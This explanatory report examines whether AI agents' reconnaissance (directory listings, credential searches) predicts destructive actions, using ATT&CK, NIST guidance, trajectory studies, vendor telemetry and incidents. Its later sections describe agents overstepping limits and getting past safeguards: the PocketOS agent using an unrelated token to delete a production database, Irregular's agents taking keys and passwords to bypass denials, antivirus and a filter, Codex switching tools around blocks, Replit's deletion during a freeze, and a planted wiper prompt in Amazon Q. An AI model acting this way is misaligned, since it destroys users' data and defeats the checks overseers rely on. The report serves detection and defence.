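# Reconnaissance by AI agents as a precursor to destructive actions

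## Reconnaissance, destructive actions and precursors

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing commands and calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. Companies use agents to write software, manage cloud accounts and test security. Much of this work consists of listing directories, searching files, and checking which programs are running and what an account is allowed to do. Steps like these, which gather information and change nothing, are called reconnaissance. They cause concern because security staff have long used the word for the scouting an intruder does before an attack, and agents have occasionally deleted data or broken services that nobody asked them to touch. The OECD's register of AI incidents includes one such case, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. People running agents could watch for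 reconnaissance and step in early if it reliably came before such damage and was otherwise rare, but agents doing nothing wrong search in much the same way.

### How an agent works

An ordinary program sends the model the user's instruction and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text that may include a request to read a file, run a shell command or call a web service. The program carries out the request, adds the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which then picks the next step. Each action carried out this way is a tool call. The loop runs until the model replies without requesting a tool or the program reaches a limit on time or cost. A session is everything from the instruction to the end of the loop, and research papers call the record of a session a trajectory.

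Suppose the owner of a small web shop asks an agent to fix invoices that print the day and the month in the wrong order. A plausible session has five calls:

1. `ls` lists the project directory. The output shows folders named `billing`, `config` and `tests`.
2. `grep -rn "strftime" billing/` searches every file in the billing folder for the function that formats dates.
3. `cat billing/invoice.py` prints the file in which the search found it.
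4. An edit swaps two characters in one line of that file.
5. `pytest tests/` runs the project's tests.

Only the fourth call changes the program. The fifth is riskier than it looks, because a test suite may create and clear a database, and which database it clears depends on a setting. The first three are reconnaissance by any definition, and the agent could not do the job without them. The model usually starts a session knowing nothing about the machine beyond the instruction and whatever the surrounding program supplies, so it would otherwise have to guess the name of the file and the line to change. Editing without looking first would make the agent less capable and quite possibly more dangerous.

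### What reconnaissance looks like

Reconnaissance here means steps that gather information about files, credentials, systems or permissions without changing them. The definition includes these steps whatever their purpose, because an observer can see a command but not the purpose behind it.

The standard vocabulary for this behaviour comes from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Its ATT&CK catalogue sorts what attackers do into tactics (the aim of a step) and techniques (the means). The Discovery tactic covers looking around a system, which helps attackers orient themselves before they decide how to act. Credential Access covers the theft of account names and passwords. Its technique closest to an agent's habits is *Credentials In Files*, which involves searching local file systems and shared drives for carelessly stored credentials, including passwords in configuration files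 or source code. Impact covers damage that disrupts the availability of systems or corrupts their data. ATT&CK also has a tactic named Reconnaissance, but it covers what an attacker learns before breaking in, so an agent searching the machine it already works on matches Discovery.

| What the agent does | A typical command | Nearest ATT&CK technique | An everyday reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches broadly for files | `find / -name "*.sql"` | File and Directory Discovery | The user mentioned a database schema and not where it is |
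| Reads through a whole folder tree | `grep -r "customer_id" .` | File and Directory Discovery | Renaming a field means finding every use of it |
| Lists running processes | `ps aux` | Process Discovery | A server will not start because another program holds its port |
| Prints environment variables (settings that a program inherits, often keys among them) | `env` | System Information Discovery, loosely | A program behaves differently on two machines |
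| Checks permissions | `id` | Permission Groups Discovery | A write to a folder has failed |
| Lists cloud resources | `aws ec2 describe-instances` | Cloud Infrastructure Discovery | The new version has to go to the right server |
| Searches for credentials | `grep -ri "api_key" ~` | Credentials In Files | A login fails and the program's key may be missing |

The right-hand column was easy to fill, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the column beside it as a warning. ATT&CK's descriptions assume an adversary. MITRE calls Discovery a "post-compromise" activity and notes that attackers often use the operating system's own tools for it. An agent on a developer's laptop hasn't compromised anything, because the developer installed it and lent it an account. Matching one of its commands to a technique therefore shows only that attackers also use that command, as they do ordinary commands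 like `ls`.

Security firms had trouble distinguishing reconnaissance from ordinary work by human users well before AI agents arrived. F5's *Overview of MITRE ATT&CK Tactic* says that Discovery, unlike the destructive stages of an attack, tends to look like normal administration, and considers it dangerous for that reason. Tripwire's *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework* rates Discovery as probably the worst tactic on which to spend a security budget for mitigation and detection, because users do many of the listed things in their daily jobs. It recommends learning what normal activity looks like first. Both are vendors' opinions and neither includes measurements, but they agree that Discovery resembles ordinary work.

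ATT&CK also does not put its tactics in a fixed order. O'Reilly's *The Adversary's Modus Operandi* explains that attackers use different tactics at different times, depending on the target and their own skills, so no single sequence would fit. Finding Discovery in a session therefore does not mean that Impact will follow. Even a real intruder may leave after Discovery. MITRE notes in several Discovery entries that what the attacker learns may shape whether the attack goes ahead at all.

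A few entries link a type of search to a specific kind of damage. According to MITRE, what attackers learn from Backup Software Discovery, the listing of backup programs and their configuration, may shape how they later destroy data or disable recovery. Attackers may also list drives and volumes to prepare for encrypting them. This suggests that an observer could learn more from what is searched for than from how much searching takes place, though a catalogue of attacker behaviour cannot show how often honest administrators check their backups.

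### What makes an action destructive

A destructive action is a step that deletes, overwrites or disables data or a service and is hard or impossible to undo. The command alone rarely shows whether a step is destructive. According to MITRE, the usual deletion commands, `rm` and `del`, often remove only the pointer to a file, so forensic tools can still recover the contents. Deleting a source file with `rm` can be undone in seconds if the file was saved in version control, which stores earlier states of files, but the same command on the only copy of a customer database may be hard or impossible to undo.

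Some of the worst steps do not look like deletion. Cloud storage follows lifecycle policies, which set how long to keep the objects in a container, and someone who edits such a policy can destroy everything inside. MITRE lists this as a separate technique. Another entry, Inhibit System Recovery, covers deleting backups and turning off recovery services. A company may not notice a missing backup for months, but without it, the company cannot recover data lost through a later mistake.

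A destructive action is a failure when it takes the agent outside its scope, meaning the files, systems and permissions that the assigned task needs and the user has allowed. A user who tells an agent to drop last year's test database wants an irreversible deletion, and the agent should carry it out. Being technically able to take an action does not put it within scope. An agent running under a developer's account can delete the production database if the account can, even though nobody decided that it should.

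Both tests have a place in ordinary incident response. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a definition from federal law. It defines an incident as an occurrence that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", or one that violates or imminently threatens to violate security or acceptable-use policies. The guidance also lists recoverability among the factors that can determine how urgently a team responds. Neither the definition nor the recoverability factor was written for agents, but both apply to them with little difficulty.

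### Precursors and indicators

NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (SP 800-61 Revision 2) sorts the signs of an incident into two groups. Precursors suggest that an incident could happen later, while indicators suggest that one may be happening now or may already have happened. The guide's examples of precursors include web server log entries from someone's use of a vulnerability scanner, and a group's public threat to attack the organisation. Its examples of indicators include an antivirus alert and repeated failed logins from an unfamiliar system.

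An agent's reconnaissance most resembles the scanner in the web log, since both gather information before any damage occurs. It differs from the precursors NIST describes because an agent's early steps are numerous and visible. NIST describes precursors as relatively rare and observes that most attacks have none that the target can detect, but this applies to a target watching strangers, who do most of their preparation elsewhere. An agent works on the organisation's own machines, often with a record of every call. An observer can therefore see its early steps but has no reason to think that any particular one matters.

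According to NIST, an organisation that detects a precursor may be able to change its defences in time, and at a minimum could monitor the likely target more closely. This in effect treats the precursor as a lead, an observation that justifies looking further but not, on its own, interrupting anyone or stopping the agent. An alert is a signal strong enough to require a prompt response from a person or an automatic control. Even indicators do not always warrant an alert. NIST warns that an accurate indicator does not necessarily mean an incident has happened, since human error can also crash a server or modify a critical file. Precursors add further uncertainty, because even when the observation is correct, the event it points to may never happen.

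When Nelson and colleagues replaced the guide with Revision 3 in April 2025, they dropped the word "precursor". Their glossary instead has "indicators of compromise", meaning signs that an attack is imminent, is under way or may already have succeeded. This covers only some of what used to count as precursors, since a threat or a scan may come weeks before anything else. The change log gives no specific reason for dropping the old pair of terms. It describes a full rewrite that shifted the focus from handling incidents to managing risk and cut material that was outdated or covered in more depth in other NIST publications. The omission therefore doesn't mean that precursors were found to be useless. Nelson and colleagues still urge organisations to catch incidents earlier in an attack, because the signs may be more obvious later but the harm may also be much larger.

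The older distinction between precursors and indicators is worth keeping for agents because it separates signals that come early enough to prevent an incident from those that come too late. However, the same action can be both. If an agent opens a password file that its task did not require, and company policy forbids this, the agent has already violated policy, and under the 2025 definition that violation can itself be an incident. Opening the file is then an indicator of that incident and perhaps a precursor of a second, worse one.

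### Three purposes behind one command

The last command in the table, `grep -ri "api_key" ~`, searches a user's home directory for keys to online services. An agent may run it for quite different purposes, where "purpose" means only what the result will be used for.

Reconnaissance may be part of understanding the task. For example, a program fails to log in to a payment service and the user asks why. The agent searches for where the program gets its key, finds a misspelt setting and corrects it, without sending the key anywhere.

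An agent may also search for a way around an obstacle. For example, a user asks it to put a new version of a website online, but its key does not permit that. The agent finds another key with broader permissions in a colleague's old script and uses it. It is still pursuing the user's goal, and no attacker is involved, but it has exceeded its scope and can now delete things it could not delete before.

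The search may also be preparation for harm. The agent may have read a web page where someone planted instructions to collect keys and then wipe the storage, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Someone may have deployed the agent to attack another company's network. The model itself may also be pursuing an outcome its users would reject.

Until the results come back, all of these sessions can leave the same line in the log. A session's purpose can also change partway through. An agent that is reading to understand a task may be denied permission and continue reading to find a way around the denial, and its commands may not change when its purpose does.

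Existing security tools tend to treat reconnaissance as a sign of an attacker. Google Cloud raises a medium-severity finding when a process inside a hosted agent runs a local reconnaissance tool, and describes the event as suggesting a "potential attacker". It tells responders to look for other findings from about the same time, which might show that the activity was malicious and not merely a failure to follow best practices. It does not mention that the agent might have run the tool because its task called for it. Such a tool may well be out of place on a hosted agent that answers customers' questions, but it would not be on a coding agent. MITRE's *Detect Access to Unsecured Credential Files Across Platforms* (2025) similarly avoids reading too much into a single event by pairing the opening of a credential file with what follows, either a suspicious process or a login with the credentials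 from the file.

Knowing an agent's purpose is not enough to predict what it will do next. An agent with an ordinary purpose can destroy a database that it mistook for a test copy, and an intruder's agent may read everything and delete nothing. A person looking at a list of search commands therefore knows neither why the agent was searching nor what it will do next. How much that person can infer about either from the commands depends first on how often the same commands appear in sessions where nothing goes wrong.

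## How much searching ordinary agents do

A coding agent working on an existing project usually takes more steps to read and search it than to change it. The ratio of reading and searching steps to editing steps varies with the model, its settings and the task, and in one user's logs it fell by about 70% in six weeks. Security software raises a growing number of alerts about these agents, but a firm that sorted about 73,000 alerts found hardly any attacks. A reconnaissance signal is useful only if it can be distinguished from this ordinary activity.

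### Why coding agents search

The model begins a session with no information about the project. Its program can't paste in every file of a large project at the start, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at each step, called its context. Engineers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code (made by Anthropic) and Codex (made by OpenAI) in their daily work between September 2025 and June 2026. Codex's context levelled off near 231,000 tokens in those sessions, while a large codebase can contain millions.

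Searching also saves money, because an agent that finds the forty lines it needs can open only those. The program resends the accumulated text at every step, so each file the agent opens makes all later steps more expensive. Zhu and colleagues estimate that, at list prices, text carried over from earlier steps accounted for 59.5% of the sessions' cost.

To find those lines, agents inspect directories, search for names or matching text, and then read all or part of a file. *TrajMark* (2026) describes the same read-only steps in three otherwise different agent programs. Each result tends to lead to another search. Suppose an agent has to rename a database field. A pattern search finds a function that uses the field, the function's file imports settings from another folder, and the agent opens those settings to see which database they point to. The agent has now read a configuration file that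 the user never mentioned and that may contain a password.

Agents also reread files. When a session nears the context limit, the program replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Zhu and colleagues found compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions. A summary does not keep every line of a file, so an agent that needs the exact text has to open the file again. It may also reopen a file to check its own edit. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), which tested models trained on recorded coding sessions, repeat reads made up 44% to 48% of file reads on two benchmarks. Repeated reading that might look suspicious in a person is routine for an agent.

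Agents can also seem to search more than human developers because they leave fuller records. *Knowledge as Code* (2026), based on 29,260 sessions run by a single developer, points out that a person who tries a command before writing code leaves no record of it, whereas an agent's session log contains the trial, output and code together.

### Counts of reading and editing

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 recorded sessions from 125 agent setups on SWE-rebench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported issues in real software projects. A rule-based program sorted every tool call into a category such as searching, reading a file, changing a file or running tests. The table shows four of the setups, which all worked on the same 110 tasks. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much the model reasons. The last column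 is the share of reads divided by the share of changes.

| Agent setup | Actions per session | Reading files | Changing files | Reads per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, generic program, high effort | 47.6 | 27.8% | 12.9% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, generic program, medium effort | 12.8 | 30.3% | 12.3% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code, low effort | 31.3 | 23.2% | 19.9% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code, extra-high effort | 54.4 | 25.2% | 15.4% | 1.6 |

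Across all twelve setups in that comparison, agents made 1.2 to 2.5 reads for every change. These ratios understate reconnaissance because Badertdinov and Golubev count directory listings and pattern searches separately from reads.

The number of actions varies much more than the mix. Opus 5 took nearly four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, though it also ran at a higher effort setting. Raising only the effort setting, from low to extra-high, added about 23 actions per session for Opus 4.8, and nearly 13 of them were exploration and reading. File reads rose from roughly 7 to 14 per session, so a rule that flagged any session with more than ten would pass the average low-effort session and flag the average extra-high one.

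An agent's habits, including how much it searches, are distinctive enough to identify it. Badertdinov and Golubev described each of 111 setups by eight measures of behaviour, including how much it explored, and left out task results and tool names. When they matched each setup's record on one half of the projects with its record on the other half, they picked the right setup 85.1% of the time, against 0.9% for guessing, although differences in the tasks may explain part of this. Spotting unusual searching would therefore require a separate baseline for each combination of model, program and effort setting, and a new one after each update.

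The counts are approximate. On a sample of 500 actions, the sorting program assigned the same main category as a panel of six language models 82.4% of the time, and no human checked the labels. All the sessions come from one benchmark, and Badertdinov and Golubev warn that the patterns may differ in real deployments.

The daily work that Zhu and colleagues recorded has a similar balance. In Claude Code, the tool for reading files accounted for 22.8% of calls, compared with 13.0% for editing files and 2.7% for writing whole ones. Another 47.0% were shell commands, which can do any of these things. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, breaks down 423,280 shell calls from a larger version of the data. Five programs that mostly search text or print parts of files (`grep`, `sed`, `head`, `tail` and `rg`) made up about a third of the programs the agents ran. This is only a rough measure of searching,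 because `sed` can also edit files and `head` often just shortens another command's output. Claude Code ran an average of 5.6 programs per shell call and Codex 1.5, so counting calls would make Codex seem to search more than Claude Code even if both did the same work.

The median session in *TraceLab* had 25 tool calls, but one in a hundred had 1,438 or more. The average user request led to 10.8 calls, close to the around 10 actions per prompt that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, though some prompts led to more than 100. A limit on the number of calls would therefore mainly catch big jobs. It would also catch struggling agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites earlier research in which failed sessions ran 12% to 82% longer than successful ones.

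The task can also reverse the balance between reading and writing. *ProgramBench* (2026) had models rebuild programs from scratch, and Claude Opus 4.7 spent 48.7% of its turns writing code. Writing also took the largest share of turns for three other models. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026), by contrast, had Claude Code find the past change that introduced a known bug, which required no editing. In 189 of 237 sessions, the agent started by searching the project's history and then inspected individual changes. Sessions like these consist almost entirely of reconnaissance, because the user asked for an investigation. In 62 of the 68 cases where all three attempts reached the same answer, the agent got there by different paths.

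Public samples probably leave out the systems where a destructive action would do the most harm. *SWE-chat* (2026) draws its almost 18,000 sessions and 2 million tool calls from early adopters who chose to publish their logs. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) covers only GitHub's Copilot agent because most other coding agents leave no public record. A company that lets agents work on its private code and production systems has little reason to publish what they do.

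### Claude Code logs from spring 2026

One heavy user's logs show how quickly the normal amount of searching can change. In April 2026, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD complained on GitHub that Claude had become much worse at programming, PC Gamer reported in *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. benvanik (2026) posted the analysis behind the complaint in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with figures from 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls across four projects between 30 January and 1 April. Claude wrote the analysis, which lacks most of January because, according to benvanik, Claude had deleted those logs.

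Until 12 February, the agent read 6.6 files for every edit. The figure fell to 2.8 over the next three weeks and to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same period, the share of edits made to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

The cause is unclear. The ratio had already dropped from 5.2 to 2.8 in mid-February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium on 4 March. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company reversed that change on 7 April after complaints. The change in effort also looks too small to explain the fall, since Opus 4.8 made 1.4 reads per change at both high and medium effort in Badertdinov and Golubev's benchmark, though the complaint concerned an earlier model. According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Anthropic's head of Claude Code also pointed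 to a change on 9 February, a date that fits better, after which the model decided how long to reason. But the user's work changed too. In early March the user went from running a few sessions at once to running five or ten across ten projects.

The agent searched most in the weeks when its user was happiest with it. As it read less, the user interrupted it more often, from 0.9 times per thousand tool calls to 5.9. Anyone who treated searching as a sign of danger would have been most worried in early February and less worried in March, when a third of the edits went to files the agent had not recently looked at. Evidence from one dissatisfied user's logs is not enough to establish that less reading leads to worse edits, but it is a good reason not to treat a low search count as a sign of safety.

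### What Sophos's software blocked

Security firms see agents through telemetry, the activity records that operating systems, security products and other software collect. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days of telemetry from Windows computers in June 2026. It examines which actions by coding agents and the programs they started triggered rules written for human intruders. Sophos counted machines instead of individual events so that one very busy agent could not dominate the results. Among rules that block an action, Credential Access accounted for 56.2% of hits and Execution, the tactic of running an attacker's code, for 28.8%.

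No other category exceeded 4.1% of the blocked activity, so Discovery, the ATT&CK tactic that covers most of what agents do when they look around, made up at most that share. This is probably because a rule that blocked `dir` or a text search would make a computer unusable. Sophos's figures therefore cover the narrow part of reconnaissance that involves passwords and keys, along with much that is not reconnaissance.

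The percentages also only compare rules with one another. Sophos does not report how many machines ran agents all week without triggering a rule, so its figures cannot show how often an ordinary session triggers one. Sophos calls the data a first pass, and The Hacker News notes that it covers one vendor's customers, not the whole industry.

The rule that produced the largest share of the credential hits catches programs that decrypt passwords and other data saved in a browser. Sophos traced one example to an add-on that lets Claude Code operate a browser for its user, and considers it almost certainly benign. On another machine, Claude Code was running with a flag that turns off its permission requests when it ran `cmdkey /list`, which lists the credentials stored in Windows. Sophos does not say what the list was for, but writes that the command alone would be enough to get an analyst on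 a call.

In a third case Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site. It used `certutil`, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads, and Sophos's software blocked it. Codex tried several variations of the command. About ten minutes after the first attempt it switched to `bitsadmin`, another built-in tool that attackers often misuse, and the software blocked that too. Sophos observes that this kind of switching used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script. Here the agent only wanted a legitimate installer, so working around a control may not be a much better warning sign than searching.

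Sophos accepts that some of its rules need tuning for agents, but argues that decrypting browser passwords or listing stored credentials is risky whoever does it. One reason to agree is that a password an agent prints for a harmless reason can stay in its context for the rest of the session, including after the agent opens a web page with planted instructions.

### What the alerts turned out to be

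Sophos counted rules that fired but did not systematically establish what caused each one to fire. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, tried to do so for the security company Intezer. Of roughly 16.9 million alerts from many organisations, about 73,000 (0.43%) involved AI tools. "Alert" here means anything that security products send to a response team, not just signals that demand a prompt response, and Intezer's system closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically.

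Fishbein classed 94.1% of the alerts as noise, meaning legitimate activity that tripped a rule. Another 5.8% were risks, where nobody had broken in but the organisation was exposed. Real attacks made up 0.02%, or about 15 alerts. None of the confirmed attacks came from an organisation's own agent, and the clear examples she gives are phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait. Alerts with titles such as "reverse shell from a coding tool" came from developers doing their jobs or rules misfiring. One rule at one customer produced 55% of the alerts rated critical, and the activity that triggered it was a coding agent setting up a shell environment.

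AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. If harmless alerts keep growing with the use of agents, a rule that is tolerable today could within months produce more alerts than people can handle, even if agents behave no worse.

Some cases in the 5.8% support Sophos's warning. In one, an agent on a Mac needed a single stored login token and wrote every secret in the system's password store to a temporary file to get it. No attacker was involved and the agent was doing its job, but for a while any program able to read that file could have taken all the secrets. Fishbein considers the main risk in this group to be agents running with permission prompts switched off, which were also the largest single source of false alarms.

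The boundaries between the groups depend on judgement. Fishbein's discussion of real attacks includes a case in which Cursor, a coding program with a built-in agent, used a known technique for extracting passwords from a computer's memory, though she thinks it was probably trying to debug something. There were only about 15 attacks, so reclassifying a handful would change their share considerably but hardly affect the 94.1%. The 94.1% is also an imperfect measure of harmless reconnaissance because it includes alerts about the installer for Anthropic's desktop app, which set off ransomware rules at several customers.

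Both firms also sell products that these findings help promote. Sophos makes the rules and says they work as designed, while Intezer sorts alerts automatically and reports that nearly all of them are noise. Both accounts can be true, since a rule can correctly detect a command that turns out to be harmless. But neither firm has published data that would let an outsider check its classifications.

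The 0.02% is also a share of alerts, and one session can raise a dozen alerts while thousands raise none. It therefore can't be used as the share of sessions that end badly, which is the base rate needed to calculate how useful a signal is. Accidents are especially likely to be missing from the 0.02%. An agent that deletes a production database with its user's own account and an ordinary command may trigger no rule written for intruders. Even if it did, the deletion wouldn't count as a real attack, because Fishbein's category covers only compromises and attackers' operations. The 73,000 alerts therefore don't show how often agents destroy things by mistake, and most of what is known about that comes from people who reported the damage afterwards.

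## How searching has led to destruction, and destruction without it

Searching contributed to some of the cases where an agent destroyed data or came close to it, and too little searching contributed to others, so what an agent searches for matters more than how much it searches. According to the founder of the software company PocketOS, an agent there ran into a login problem, searched for a key and used it to delete a production database. Attackers can also plant instructions that make an agent search on their behalf, and a university prototype shows how a list of files can serve as a list of targets. In several other cases, the agent searched too little and deleted something it had misidentified.

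### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 an agent deleted its production database. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave his account as the company's founder about 30 hours later. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and Crane describes this sequence:

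1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them.
2. It came across a credential mismatch, meaning that a key or password was not the one a service expected.
3. It chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It searched for a token, a string of characters that authorises requests to a service, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
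5. It sent Railway one deletion request with that token. Railway asked for no confirmation, and the volume was gone in nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. Railway did not restrict tokens to particular operations or environments, so this one could also delete storage. Crane writes that he did not know this. The volume held production data, and Railway kept the volume's backups inside it, so the same request destroyed both. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers were arriving to collect their cars.

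Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane later confirmed the data had been recovered, and ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive with helping to restore it. The deletion was still hard to undo, since more than 30 hours later Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The incident happened on Friday 24 April, because Crane's post calls 23 April the day before it. ChatAI gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

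Nearly all of this relies on Crane's account. He was closely involved, and he quotes Railway's documentation on its backups and its chief executive's reply that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". But he was in a dispute with his suppliers and had contacted lawyers. His post is inconsistent in one place, where he complains that the chief executive has not responded publicly, even though he has already quoted that reply, which was to a public message. He includes the deletion command and the agent's later explanation, but not the log of the steps in between.

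The evidence for why the agent took those steps is weaker still, because it comes from the agent itself. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that the chatbot reported about itself. A model answering such a question can draw on the text of the session, including its own commands, but it has no separate record of why it chose them. A log could confirm the agent's statement that it never read Railway's documentation, but its statement that it guessed may just be a plausible explanation composed afterwards.

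The search's value as a warning depends on whether the agent had already decided to delete. If it had, as Crane says, the search was already part of carrying out the deletion, and an observer could have stepped in only between the search and the deletion request. If the agent found the token first and then considered what it could do with it, the warning came earlier. Crane gives no times for the search or the decision, and the nine seconds cover only the deletion.

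A search for tokens would at least be consistent with Opus 4.6's reported behavior. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's own report on the model, which mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use.

### Obstacles in Irregular's tests

Agents have reacted to obstacles in similar ways in experiments. For *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026), Irregular, which tests the security of AI systems, built a simulated network for a fictional firm and gave agents office jobs there. The agents' standing instructions did not mention security or hacking.

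One pair of agents had to fetch a document from the firm's internal wiki but was denied access. The agent in charge would not let the task stop there, so the other agent read the wiki's source code, found a secret key and used it to gain administrator access. Elsewhere on the network, an agent running a backup server had to download a file that Windows' security software blocked as malware. The agent tried to switch the software off but lacked permission. It then searched scripts on the machine, found an administrator's password, switched off the protection and completed the download.

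In both experiments, the agent was refused, searched for something that would give it more authority, and used what it found. Acquiring someone else's access this way is more serious than Codex's attempts to download the Python installer in other ways, which used only the permissions it already had.

Irregular also had two agents draft social media posts, a task that involved hardly any searching. A filter blocked a post because it contained a password. One agent persuaded the other to drop its objections, and they disguised the password so that the filter missed it. A malicious user had asked for a post containing the password, although Irregular writes that adversarial prompting played no part in its results.

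None of these agents deleted data. Switching off security software disables a service, but an administrator can usually switch it back on. The experiments are therefore evidence that an obstacle can lead an agent to unauthorised access, but the evidence that this can lead to destruction comes from incidents such as PocketOS.

They also don't show how often this happens. Irregular reports offensive behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs", but its summary gives no number. The researchers placed an obstacle in each agent's way and included encouragement in the agents' instructions, such as telling an agent to analyse an error and find a way to proceed. Irregular considers this kind of encouragement common and thinks it contributed to the behaviour, along with unrestricted tools and pressure from other agents. An agent with narrower tools and an instruction to report refusals might behave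 quite differently.

Irregular and Zenity have proposed different explanations for the pattern. Irregular compares the agents to security researchers, who investigate an "access denied" message where most employees would stop. In Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*, the security company Zenity offers a simpler hypothesis, that models try to get around whatever blocks a task because training rewards them for completing tasks. Zenity Labs adds that nobody can be certain what triggered the deletion at PocketOS without the whole session, including the instructions and the results of each tool call.

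### Instructions planted in Amazon's coding assistant

An agent can also search and delete because an attacker has told it to. In July 2025, an attacker put such an instruction into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that built the extension held a GitHub token with overly broad permissions, which the attacker used to add malicious code to the extension's public source code. The next release automatically included that code.

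SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), citing the news site 404 Media, dates the attacker's first submission to 13 July and the release of the altered version to 17 July. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, though that figure doesn't show how many received the altered version. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the attacker planted instructions for the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources, including storage, servers and user accounts, and presented this as a cleaning job.

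AWS found that a syntax error had kept the code from running and that no customer's systems had changed. It withdrew the release and published a corrected one.

Because the instruction never ran, there is no session to examine for reconnaissance. An agent following it would probably have had to list the developer's storage and servers, since an outsider could not know their names. It would have had less reason to search for keys, because a developer's assistant may already have access to the developer's cloud account. An observer might have seen only an ordinary listing of cloud resources, followed by the deletions. There was a better chance to stop the attack days earlier, when the change entered the source code and no agent had yet received it.

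### A prototype that searches for its targets

Researchers at New York University have built a program in which searching determines what gets destroyed. The security company ESET made it public in *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025). Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals files so that its operators can demand payment. ESET had found samples of the program on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and named them PromptLock. The university researchers then told ESET that the samples closely resembled their prototype. ESET took this as support for its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept and not working malware in circulation.

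*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes ransomware in which a program on the victim's computer takes a language model through a fixed series of stages. The model first lists the files in the user's home directory and picks out the ones that look sensitive. Based on the kind of machine, it then chooses whether to copy those files to the attacker, encrypt them or destroy them. The action applies only to the selected files, so any file the search misses is unaffected.

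The researchers tested two freely downloadable models on three kinds of machine. For each kind they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files, with ten sensitive files in every set.

| Machine | Files listed | Sensitive files identified (smaller model / larger model) | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 99% | 78% / 83% | Copy the files out |
| Company server | 98% | 72% / 78% | Encrypt the files |
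| Industrial controller | 98% | 38% / 48% | Destroy the files |

The models chose these actions in every run except one, in which the smaller model decided to both copy and encrypt a server's files. Both models listed files easily but had much more trouble choosing among them. Raz and colleagues suggest that the controller's important files matter to its operation but aren't private, so a model may have to read them to see their value. The larger model reportedly succeeded at choosing targets in 90% to 100% of runs. The researchers define success as finding all ten sensitive files, so that rate can't be true if the model identified 69% of them on average.

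The prototype shows that an agent can turn a file listing into a list of targets. Because the researchers' program prescribed the order of the steps, it is not evidence that agents generally search before they destroy something. Coding agents list files all the time, so an observer could learn more from the next step, when the program opens tax returns or exported passwords that no task requires.

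On the controller, more than half of the important files survived because the models did poor reconnaissance. But when an agent is trying to do what its user asked, poor reconnaissance makes it more likely to lose files.

### Deletion after too little inspection

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the platform. Fortune reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it answered that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty.

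An empty result can mean that data is missing, that the query contains a mistake, or that the program is connected to the wrong database. A few more reads, such as printing the database's name or counting the rows in a table, could have helped distinguish these possibilities without changing anything. If the agent's explanation is right, it made a change after an ambiguous result when it should have checked further.

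Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and that this should never have been possible. The published accounts do not mention the agent searching for extra access, and it did not need any. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases.

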